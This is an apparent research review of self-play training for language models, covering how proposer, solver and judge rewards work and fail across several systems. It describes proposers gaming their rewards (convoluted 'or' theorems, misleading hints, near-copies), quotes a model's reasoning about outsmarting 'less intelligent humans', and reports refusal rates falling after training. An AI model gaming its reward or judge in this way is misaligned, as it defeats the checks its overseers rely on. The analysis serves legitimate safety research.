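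None of the seven criteria covers whether the task is possible. After 500 training iterations, one published instruction was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, another was a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, a third was a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. All three are clear and specific. The solver's response noted that the submarine might be impossible but still gave a design. It put the pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. Three examples cannot establish a trend, but they are consistent with drift towards tasks of borderline validity under a judge that checks only for clarity.

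### One model in three roles

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as proposer, solver and judge. The questions range over mathematics, code and general knowledge, so no program could check them all. The proposer's reward is

(quality + difficulty + format) / 3

Quality is the judge's score for the question. Difficulty is one minus the judge's average score for five of the solver's answers. Format is 1 if the output contains exactly one tagged question, 0.5 if it contains several and 0 if it contains none.

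The judge scores each question from 1 to 10. Under the rubric, questions that are unsolvable, contradictory, unsafe or overly open-ended must score 1 to 3. Ambiguous questions usually score 4 to 7, and only clear, solvable questions may score 8 to 10. The system rescales the score to between 0 and 1 and keeps questions below 0.7 out of the solver's training pool. In the best-performing version, the proposer writes about half of its new questions as harder variants of questions from the pool.

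Because the reward is a sum, difficulty can make up for poor quality. The scores in this example are invented.

| Question | Quality | Average answer score | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Clear and hard | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Unsolvable, judge notices | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Unsolvable, judge approves the question but not the answers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

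An unsolvable question that the judge catches earns as much as a clear, easy one, whereas R-Quest gives such a question a negative reward. An unsolvable question earns the highest reward when the judge misses the flaw but still gives the answers low scores. If the judge misses the flaw and gives the answers high scores, the question looks easy and earns only 0.67. Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so no term in the reward kept the proposer close to its starting mix of questions.

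### What the judge is trained to do

The judge's own reward depends only on the format of its output, not on whether its verdict is correct. It gets 1 for exactly one tagged score, 0.5 for several and 0 for none, so a judge that gave every question a tagged 9 would earn the full reward. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role. Once every verdict is well formed, every reward equals that average and the judge gets no further training signal.

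The verdicts are still informative, at least at the start, because the model could already recognise many bad questions before training. The best version raised the average over 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 59.87. Without the quality filter, the average was 56.15, so most of the gain disappeared. Removing the filter lowered the average by only about one point on the 14 benchmarks related to the questions that seeded the pool, but by more than eight points on the other eight.

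This does not show that the judge can detect subtle flaws. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the filter also removes output that is not a question, such as a leftover placeholder or a description of what the proposer was supposed to write. A placeholder between the right tags gets the full format score, so it could have reached the solver in the run without the filter. Sorting a sample of the rejected questions by type of flaw would show how much of the filter's value comes from removing output like this.

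Leaving out the judge's training lowered the average by 2.63 points, to 57.24. The judge would probably still have changed as the model learned to write and answer questions, rather than staying frozen, because all three roles share one set of weights and Chen, Wang and colleagues do not describe keeping a separate copy. It would have missed only the training in formatting, which matters because the system falls back on a neutral score when it cannot read a verdict. The drop may therefore reflect less readable verdicts rather than less accurate ones. Leaving out the solver's training lowered the average by 2.08 points, and leaving out the proposer's lowered it by 1.97. Without repeated runs, the differences between these three drops are too small to rank the roles.

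### Steady acceptance when the judge is the proposer

The pool of accepted questions kept growing throughout training, which Chen, Wang and colleagues take as a sign that "question quality remains high". Acceptance rates are weak evidence of quality even when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Here the same model writes and judges the questions, so the judge's standards could also have slipped during training. The judge isn't rewarded for leniency, but an update that makes the model more likely to write a certain kind of question may also make that kind look normal when the model judges it.

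Shared weights cause problems even before training, because the judge lacks whatever knowledge the proposer lacks. One published question that received a high score asks which of four salt-water recipes is best for gargling if the mixture must not be bitter and must keep a neutral pH. Two of the recipes combine salt and baking soda at slightly different strengths, and baking soda makes water alkaline. The other two use sugar, which does not. The question has no clearly right answer, but a model that treats baking soda as pH-neutral would have no basis for marking it down. In another example, the judge writes that it cannot easily tell whether a 15-by-15 number puzzle has a solution, then calls the puzzle feasible and gives it a 4. That score kept the puzzle out of the pool, but the judge had not determined whether the puzzle was valid.

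Two tests that take little compute would separate the explanations. First, the final judge could rescore questions from early in training. If it accepted more of them than the early judge did, it had become more lenient. Second, the untrained model could score late questions. If it accepted them at the same rate as the final judge, the judge had probably not become more lenient, although both might miss the same flaws. A judge from another model family would be a better check, but it could also be wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained against its own judge produced wrong answers that judges from other families also accepted more often as training went on.

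The strongest evidence against serious decay is that the solver improved for more than 250 steps, compared with 45 in R-Zero. The benchmarks have answer keys, and for most of them a much larger model checked the answers against the key, so the gain is not an artefact of the 3B judge. The gain shows that enough of the questions were useful, but not what share were valid or whether that share rose or fell. Chen, Wang and colleagues report no outside check of the questions.

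*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a model that adapt to each other without an outside anchor can settle on shared shortcuts. It cites an experiment in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge. Multi-Agent Evolve's only anchors are what the model knew at the start and, in most versions, 967 real questions without answers. Another version, with 16 questions the model had written itself, still scored 58.51, so 300 steps were evidently too few to cause a general collapse.

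The judge also screens for harm, because its rubric requires a score of 1 to 3 for an unsafe question. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judge gave a low score because a question was unsafe, or which unsafe questions it missed. The difficulty reward could work against the screen. The judge is supposed to give high marks only to answers that fully address the question, so it would probably give a refusal a low mark, which would make the harmful request look difficult. If the judge scored the request as unsafe, the solver would not train on it, but the proposer could still receive as much reward as for a clear, easy question. If the judge missed it, the solver would receive more reward for complying than for refusing. Difficulty has no such connection with harm in a loop that generates only mathematics problems.

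### J-Zero judges the answers and not the tasks

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended requests, such as emails, advice and travel plans, as well as some mathematics and code. The proposer and solver start as copies of one base model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge is a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which is built on Llama and shares no weights with the proposer. It reads a task and an answer and returns a number. J-Zero adds no data of its own, but the judge had already been trained on preference data.

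The judge never scores a task by itself. If r is the average score of the solver's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, a correctly tagged task earns the proposer

max(0, 1 − r − repetition penalty)

The penalty is the same kind of wording check that R-Zero uses, and a task with bad tags earns −1 or less. The reward does not depend on whether the task makes sense. It also does not peak at medium difficulty, so a request that nobody could answer well earns the most.

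A filter stops some of these tasks from reaching the solver. The system collects several answers to each candidate task and keeps the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most, which excludes tasks where every answer is equally bad. But a contradictory request can also produce varied scores, for instance if some answers point out the contradiction and others ignore it.

Invalid tasks may do less damage in J-Zero than in R-Zero, where any label for a broken question is wrong. If a request for a travel plan leaves out the budget, a good answer can state an assumed budget, and a good judge can reward that. J-Zero implicitly assumes that a judge of answers can handle any task the proposer writes. This assumption is most doubtful for mathematics and coding tasks, and for tasks unlike those the judge learned from.

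### Preference pairs without the judge's scores

Chu and colleagues wanted the judge to improve as the solver improved. Training the judge on its own rankings could have reinforced its biases, so they built pairs of answers in which the better answer is determined by how each was produced.

In a role pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because training has rewarded the solver for good answers and the proposer only for hard tasks. In an amplification pair, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Role pairs teach the judge to recognise answers below the solver's current level, and amplification pairs are supposed to show it answers above that level.

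The judge then minimises

−log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

where J is its raw score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the judge puts the "better" answer one point ahead, the loss is about 0.31. If it puts it one point behind, the loss is about 1.31. A wrong label therefore trains the judge to prefer the worse answer.

Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in training, to choose the better answer in each pair. Its choice matched the label for 87.9% of the role pairs at first and about 66% later. For amplification pairs, agreement began at 21.1%, stayed below 50% for three rounds and eventually reached 70 to 80%. Splitting a task evidently makes the answer worse until the solver can handle the parts.

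The judge trained on equal numbers of role pairs and amplification pairs, so in the first round only about 55% of its labels matched Opus's choices, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Consistent with this, a version with a frozen judge kept pace with full J-Zero for about three rounds and then stopped improving. Retraining therefore seems to have added little until the amplification labels became mostly right. J-Zero might do better if it used only role pairs at first.

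Chu and colleagues attribute the falling agreement on role pairs to harder tasks, on which the solver and the proposer both struggle. Broken tasks would also lower agreement, since neither model can give a good answer to a request that makes no sense. The check compared answers, so it cannot distinguish hard tasks from broken ones.

Even when the labels are correct, the judge could learn the wrong thing from them. If the solver's answers have a recognisable style, the judge can get the role pairs right by favouring that style, and the solver would then earn more reward for exaggerating it. Training on combined answers might similarly lead the judge to favour length. Chu and colleagues have some evidence against this. On RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly. A judge that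 had learned to reward polish should have become worse at these. However, the test does not use the proposer's own tasks, where the pressure on the judge is greatest.

### How much the retraining added

J-Zero beat R-Zero, the stronger of two earlier systems in the comparison, by an average of 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds, while the earlier systems peaked after two. Other language models graded the open-ended answers, so the gains on checkable answers are stronger evidence.

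Retraining the judge accounts for only part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero. With the smaller model, J-Zero led by 4.74 points on checkable answers and 8.15 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, it still led by 3.08 and 3.71 points. That part of the lead may come simply from having a reward model, which R-Zero lacks. Retraining added the remaining 1.66 and 4.44 points.

Chu and colleagues think the frozen-judge version stalled because the solver had reached the limit of what the judge could distinguish. The solver might instead have learned to exploit the judge, in which case its benchmark scores should eventually have fallen. Their graph stops at each version's best round, so it would not show a fall. A simple limit also does not easily explain why a frozen judge with 3 billion parameters produced a better solver on open-ended tasks than a frozen judge with 8 billion (19.58 against 16.37).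 Retraining the judge helped at both sizes.

The gains also depend on the model being trained. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, J-Zero added 1.89 points on tasks with checkable answers but only 0.35 on open-ended tasks.

Chu and colleagues do not report what share of the proposer's tasks were valid in any round. The five tasks they publish look ordinary, among them a family trip to Paris and a marketing plan for a coffee shop, but they do not say which rounds these come from. They already had Opus read tasks from every round to compare the answers, so asking it whether each task made sense would have taken little extra work.

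J-Zero has no harm screen for tasks either. Its judge does seem able to distinguish good responses to harmful requests from bad ones, since it scored about 98.7% on RM-Bench's safety pairs before and after retraining. If the solver complied with a harmful request, the judge would probably give the answer a low score. The proposer would then get a higher reward for such requests, and the solver would learn to refuse them. If the solver already refused them, the proposer would gain little. This process could be useful safety training, at least in a system that only produces text.

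### G-Zero replaces the judge with a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of judges by not using one. Their proposer writes a request together with a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint:

δ = average over tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, hint)]

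One published request is for a pitch email about school art programmes, and the hint is to open with an anecdote or statistic and present the money as an investment. Its δ is 0.056, so the hint made each token (a word or part of one) of the original answer about 5% less likely on average.

The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. Without the length penalty, the proposer could shift the solver's predictions just by writing long hints. The penalty for a 500-character hint is 0.09, more than the average δ in any category of request that the solver trained on. The solver then learns to prefer the answer it writes with the hint to the one it writes without it.

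This assumes that a hint that changes the answer also improves it. But δ measures only the size of the change, so a misleading hint can score as well as a helpful one. The email written with the hint opens with a statistic about students in the arts, which no step of the loop checks for accuracy. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that the method works under idealised conditions, one of which is that few of the pairs are labelled the wrong way round. Chu and colleagues tested this for J-Zero with an outside judge, but Huang, Liu and colleagues did not do so for their method.

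They do discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ before training the solver, partly because those hints may reveal the answer. This also keeps the most extreme hints from the solver, although the proposer is still rewarded for them. But the cut is relative, so if the proposer learned to write only bad hints, half of them would still pass.

Two rounds raised the average over seven measures from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An exploratory third round with Llama failed because the solver's answers had become so short that the filters rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. Huang, Liu and colleagues blame the failure partly on a training method that favoured short answers and partly on reward hacking, which occurred even with the judge removed, as the proposer wrote increasingly odd hints that changed the solver's predictions without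 helping it.

They also warn of "value drift", in which a model trained only on its own signals becomes less helpful or less safe, and recommend a safety check after training. They did not measure this drift, since their benchmarks cover mathematics, instruction following and chat but not safety.

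## Self-Guided Self-Play: a judge that keeps theorem statements clean

The Lean compiler checks every proof, so a system that trains on Lean theorems needs no judge to grade the answers. Bailey and colleagues instead used a judge to keep the proposer's theorems useful for training.

A proof checker cannot do this, because it confirms only that a theorem follows from its premises. If the premises contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a vacuous theorem can have a valid proof. A theorem with consistent premises can also be true but of little use. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained an earlier Lean prover partly on its own conjectures. One of these states that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0.

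Dong and Ma's proposer learned from conjectures that the solver had proved at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its 32 attempts. To discourage artificially hard statements, they divided the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement, and dropped the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios. A long statement with a short proof is probably harder to read than to prove. But this rule only compares conjectures with each other, so if they all became convoluted, it would still keep four fifths.

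### One round of training

Bailey and colleagues replaced the rule with a language model. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as it can. These come from a collection of school and undergraduate problems that other researchers had translated into Lean automatically. Such translations often contain errors. When Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements from a similar collection, they found 13 unprovable. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems whose negation another prover could prove, and then any that GPT-5 mini labelled unsolvable. Some unprovable targets probably remain, so even a perfect solver might not prove them all.

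The proposer, the solver and the judge, called the Guide, all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. It follows instructions poorly, and as a judge it used the required format only 54.7% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples, which raised this rate to over 99%, and then froze its weights.

Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be simpler and help with the proof.
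2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except for theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The Guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer trains on a reward that depends on this score.

The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a solve-rate term. This term is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. With eight attempts, the term is at most 7/8.

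For the second term, the Guide rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

except that a complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes it 0. The best possible score is 8.

Bailey and colleagues publish two theorems that proposers wrote for the same target, a statement about the sides of a triangle. The proposer trained with the Guide assumed that the sides were in order of length, an assumption that a proof by cases would need. The proposer trained without it wrote a convoluted statement with several alternatives joined by "or". The table adds a third theorem, on an unrelated subject, and uses invented ratings for all three.

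| Theorem | Proved | Solve-rate term | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides in order | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Alternatives joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean but unrelated | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.50 |

The convoluted theorem would get a higher reward than the useful one if only the solve-rate term counted, but the Guide reduces its reward to zero. The unrelated theorem still gets two thirds of the useful theorem's reward, so the formula penalises clutter much more than irrelevance.

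A copy of the target gets a relevance rating of 0, but the Guide can still give it a score of 3 if it is clean. The copy will usually get no reward, however, because the solver has never proved the target and will usually fail on the copy too, which makes the solve-rate term 0.

The Guide's score affects only the proposer's reward and never keeps a theorem from the solver. If the solver proves the convoluted theorem once in eight attempts, it trains on that proof even though the Guide gave the theorem a score of 0. Any benefit from the Guide must therefore come from changes in what the proposer writes.

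### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions and with training the solver on the targets alone. For each system, they fitted a curve to the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, then extrapolated it to estimate the share it would approach with unlimited training.

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer is trained | Guide | Result |
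|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no Guide, better than targets alone |
| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No better than targets alone |

Without the Guide, the share of the proposer's theorems whose conclusions join alternatives with "or" rose to over 80%, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The proposer's conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the targets. The solver proved enough of these theorems to get more training material than in the full system, but it proved fewer targets. With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions and the average length both stayed close to those of the targets.

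The effect on the solver was much smaller. The fitted limits differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. When the researchers refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and removing the last 30% of the data lowered it by 1.6%. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the Guide helped the solver.

The full system's lead throughout training is somewhat stronger evidence. However, the curves count every target proved so far, so an early lead can persist, and Bailey and colleagues report no repeated runs. The proposer's theorems became convoluted at about 4 million generated outputs, but the full system was ahead before then, so convoluted theorems cannot explain all of its lead. Others could repeat the comparison, since Bailey and colleagues have published a separate script for each version, and one machine with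 eight GPUs can run them.

Most of the system's advantage came from showing the proposer an unsolved target. The full system's fitted limit was 7% higher than with training on the targets alone, and most of this gain remained without the Guide. When the proposer saw no target, it wrote many difficult theorems, but they did not help the solver prove more targets.

When the proposer was frozen, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, which left less and less to train on. In this experiment, even a proposer that had learned to write convoluted theorems was more useful than the frozen one. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed model to write related problems.

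### How the proposer exploited the solve rate

The convoluted theorems are a clear case of the proposer hacking its solve-rate reward. R-Zero's proposer could earn a high reward for questions with no right answer, because the solve rate there measured only agreement. In Lean, the solve rate was accurate because every success was a real proof, but a low solve rate does not mean that a theorem is worth learning from.

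The logic of "or" may explain why the proposer favoured it. To prove "A or B or C", the solver needs to prove only one of the three, so the statement is in principle no harder than its easiest part. But the solver must find that part and may often fail, which produces the low but nonzero solve rate that earns the highest reward. The same statement makes a poor lemma because it leaves open which part is true, so a proof that uses it has to deal with all three. Bailey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

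The paper's counts of "or" and measurements of length are a useful check because they do not depend on the Guide's scores. They show that the Guide restrained the proposer in the ways the rubric describes, but they cover only conclusions. The rubric deducts at most one point for premises, and only for unnecessary ones, so a proposer could move the complexity into premises that the proof needs. Measuring the premises as well would show whether this happened.

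The Guide's average score started and stayed high, while the solve-rate term rose. A steady score does not rule out that the proposer was exploiting the Guide. But raising an already high score would have added little to the proposer's reward, which may help explain why a frozen judge worked for about 200 rounds.

Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that the solver proved. As the solver came closer to proving each one, it trained more often on the proposer's theorems for that target. They would expect this if those theorems helped. But a solver improving for any reason will prove more of the proposer's theorems over time. The same analysis for targets that it never proved would show whether the pattern is evidence that the theorems helped.

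The Guide also depends on the solver's training method, because its score has no effect when the solve-rate term is 0. When the researchers used CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, the solver's attempts became so similar that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer then earned almost no reward, and the full system did no better than CISPO without a proposer.

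Lean already does much of what the strict gate did for Pu and colleagues, so these results need not conflict with their finding that such a gate matters more for stability than the choice of reward. They also tested solvers in a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Solvers trained on the correct outputs did not collapse there even without a gate, but their accuracy stayed close to where it started, so reliable answers can prevent a collapse without making the tasks useful.

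### People found the flaws first

Some of the guidance in Self-Guided Self-Play came from outside the system. Before the main experiments, Bailey and colleagues ran the system for a long time and read the theorems it produced. Each time they found a flaw, they changed the Guide's prompt so that it would give theorems with that flaw lower scores. They note that the details of the prompt greatly affect what the proposer writes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the examples used to fine-tune the Guide, so the Guide may have learned some of that model's judgments along with the format.

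The final rubric gives a score of 0 to conclusions that join several unrelated clauses with "or", the flaw that became dominant when the researchers removed the Guide. They had probably seen this flaw in the trial run and written the rubric to prevent it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small model can apply a human-written standard to far more theorems than people could read, but not that the model would have noticed the flaw by itself. The researchers could have tested that by running the system with their first version of the prompt, or by using the final version unchanged in another field.

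If the main problem is long conclusions full of "or", a program that counts words and symbols might restrain the proposer as well as a model judge does. Bailey and colleagues did not try such a rule in their system. Self-Guided Self-Play overtook Dong and Ma's system, which uses a rule about proof length, after about a million generated outputs. But the two systems also differ in how they train the solver and in which theorems they show the proposer, so this result doesn't show that a model judges better than a rule.

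### A fixed standard for a changing solver

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the solver improves. Their rubric could make this worse, because the rule that removes clutter from easier mathematics could also remove the untidy technical lemmas with many cases that difficult proofs sometimes need. A highly relevant lemma without unnecessary premises scores 6 if the Guide rates its complexity as 2, but 0 if the rating is 3.

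They suggest training the Guide on the solver's progress, for example by labeling a theorem good if the solver proves its target soon afterwards. As in J-Zero, the benefit of retraining the judge would depend on how accurate the labels are. They could be quite inaccurate, because the solver might prove the target for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

### More theorems without more reach

Chen and Li offer a theoretical account of how a solver can keep learning theorems while making little progress. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if any prover of a given type would succeed about equally often on both. A simple proposer starts from a known theorem and moves to a random neighbour. Chen and Li prove that in a well-connected network, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. But this growth is not enough, because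 the theorems could all be closely related, such as arithmetic problems of increasing complexity.

Suppose the network consists of dense clusters, and each theorem has 100 neighbours in its own cluster and 4 in others. A random step leaves the cluster about 4% of the time (4 in 104). Chen and Li propose choosing among neighbours so that the regions they lead to overlap as little as possible. In an idealised network, the 100 similar neighbours then count roughly as one option and each of the 4 outside neighbours as a separate option, so a step leaves the cluster about 80% of the time.

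They have not tested the method on a real prover. It also measures variety rather than usefulness, so it would count a cluster of convoluted theorems as new. It does not aim at particular targets, and such targeting seems to have mattered most in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, tries to measure directly what the Guide can only estimate, which is how much a task would help the solver. It uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change a model's parameters. If g is the gradient for a solution to the new task and g_ref is the gradient for a reference solution, then a small training step of size η on the new task improves the solver's performance on the reference by about

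η (g · g_ref)

This product also grows with the length of g, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An earlier method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and then tests the copy, which is more direct but takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay*, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of the gradient method took 95.

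On coding tasks, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Over three runs, the solver averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks, compared with 56.9% when the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty. On mathematics, the averages were 50.4% and 47.7%, but this gap is less certain because the runs varied so much. A single run with no reward for the proposer reached 48.0% on mathematics, so rewarding only difficulty apparently didn't help there.

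*CompassPlay* also used the 3,323 Lean theorems, but it showed its proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and used that proof as the reference. This is why the near-copies described earlier were so highly rewarded. In one round, 77.5% of the eligible theorems differed from the one shown only in name. The proposer in Self-Guided Self-Play saw only unsolved targets, so it could not copy a theorem that the solver had already proved.

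The novelty factor that stopped the copying is the share of distinct symbols and words across the two statements that appear in only one of them. With this factor, the solver had proved 2,031 targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with a reward for difficulty alone. It reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method was run once, and the lead of 21 theorems is small enough to be due to chance.

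The gradient reward needs no rubric for what a good theorem looks like, but people still had to notice the copying and correct for it. A proposer might get around this correction by adding unrelated clauses to a copy, because the novelty factor would rise while the gradient might still point in much the same direction. For example, if a plain copy uses 20 distinct symbols and words and the added clauses double that number, the novelty factor goes from 0 to 0.5. *CompassPlay* measures how many theorems are near-copies but not how long or convoluted they are, so Bailey and colleagues' measures, the number of times "or" appears and the length of the conclusion, would be a useful test here too.

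## Absolute Zero: harmless-looking tasks and weaker refusals

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to write and solve coding tasks without outside data. It relied only on a program to check the answers, whereas Self-Guided Self-Play also used a language-model judge. Other researchers later found that the trained models gave harmful answers more often than the models they started from, although the training tasks appear to have been harmless.

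### Three tasks from one program

Each task has three parts: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list, the input is [3, 9, 4] and the output is 13. The system can hide any one part and ask the solver for it:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives 13 counts, so [13, 0] would be correct.
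- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short message, and writes a program. The system tests this program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and the system runs the program to get the output. For induction, the system picks an earlier program, and the proposer writes new inputs and the message.

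The solver attempts each task eight times. If the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, the proposer gets a reward of 1 − s; otherwise it gets 0. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

This loop raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated tasks. Training the proposer contributed little. In a test on a related model, the average was 46.8 with a trained proposer and 45.4 with one that was only prompted.

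### What the safety check covers

A proposed program must run without an error and return something, avoid certain Python modules, and return the same output when run twice. A proposal that fails any of these checks gets a reward of −1, so the checks both filter proposals and contribute to the reward.

The repeat run resembles the gate that kept Pu and colleagues' solvers stable, but it may be weaker because the published code calls the function twice within one Python process. Python normally changes its randomised hashing only between processes, so a program whose output depends on hashing could give the same output both times and pass.

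Zhao and colleagues call the check on modules "program safety", and it is meant to protect the Python environment. The published list has 15 forbidden modules. Some, such as "subprocess", could let a program affect the system outside it, while others, such as "random" and "datetime", mainly make results harder to repeat. The proposer's prompts for deduction and abduction also forbid reading files and making network requests.

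None of these checks tests what a program is for. A function that ranks job applicants by ethnic group would pass because it needs only a list and a sort, while a harmless puzzle about leap years would fail if it imported "calendar". No language model judges whether a task is harmful, and unlike OMNI-EPIC's prompts, the proposer's prompts contain no instruction to generate harmless tasks.

### The "uh-oh moment"

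The paper's best-known safety finding is a passage of reasoning from a version trained on Llama-3.1-8B. While planning a new task at step 132, the model wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function to keep machine learning models guessing, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and describe the reasoning as unexpected and potentially unsafe. They report several worrying passages from the Llama model but publish only this one and don't say how many they found. They conclude that self-play still needs oversight and acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a system safely.

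The context makes the passage less alarming. The prompt instructs the proposer to write a program whose output is difficult to predict, and describes the task as an IQ test for a "test subject". The stated plan to outsmart readers is partly a grandiose restatement of this instruction, though the model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself.

A single passage can show only that the model can produce such text, not how often it does, whether training made it more common, or whether it affected the task. Zhao and colleagues do not publish the function that followed, which may have been an ordinary puzzle. Giving the untrained model the same prompt a few thousand times and counting similar passages would show whether training had anything to do with it.

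### What the models refused before and after training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of systems that improve themselves. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour. The systems they tested included four released Absolute Zero models, which they compared with the Qwen2.5 models that training had started from. The four did not include the Llama model behind the "uh-oh moment".

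All four benchmarks consist of harmful requests. HarmBench has 400, HEx-PHI has 300, and the SALAD-Bench subset has about 21,300. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code and was run only on the coding models. The first three columns of results give the share of answers rated safe, and the last gives the share of requests refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
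|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 comparisons show a decline, though some of the drops are small. The smaller base model lost 4.5 points on HarmBench, or 18 requests out of 400, and a drop of that size might depend on which requests were chosen. SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out that explanation for its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points.

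An answer can be scored as safe without being a refusal. HEx-PHI, for example, counts an answer as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five scores, so a model that tries to help with a crime but does it badly can still pass. Part of the decline in safe answers could therefore come from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

RedCode-Gen provides clearer evidence about refusals because only answers that plainly decline count as refusals, not useless code. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and 1 afterwards. These requests resemble the training tasks most closely, since both ask for code, so training may have less effect on refusals of other kinds of request.

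To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues also repeated the Absolute Zero training themselves. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base and coding models for 200 steps and tested each on HarmBench every ten steps. The smoothed curves trend downward, and the researchers conclude that the damage accumulates gradually. The curves track the models' answers, so they do not show whether the tasks were changing too.

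Two other self-training systems became less safe. AgentGen, which writes environments and planning tasks, scored lower on a safety benchmark for agents. SEAgent learns to use a computer from tasks that another model makes gradually harder. It completed something unsafe in 39.5% of 140 test cases before training and in 55.3% afterwards. SEAgent had also become much more skilled, which by itself would let it finish more unsafe tasks. But it also started work on a request it had refused before training, which was to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

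### Harmful tasks or ordinary training

These results support the claim that models refuse less after self-play, but they do not show that the proposer's tasks became harmful. The only evidence on the tasks suggests that they did not. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that they examined the tasks and solutions generated while training the smaller coding model and found ordinary coding material with nothing explicitly unsafe.

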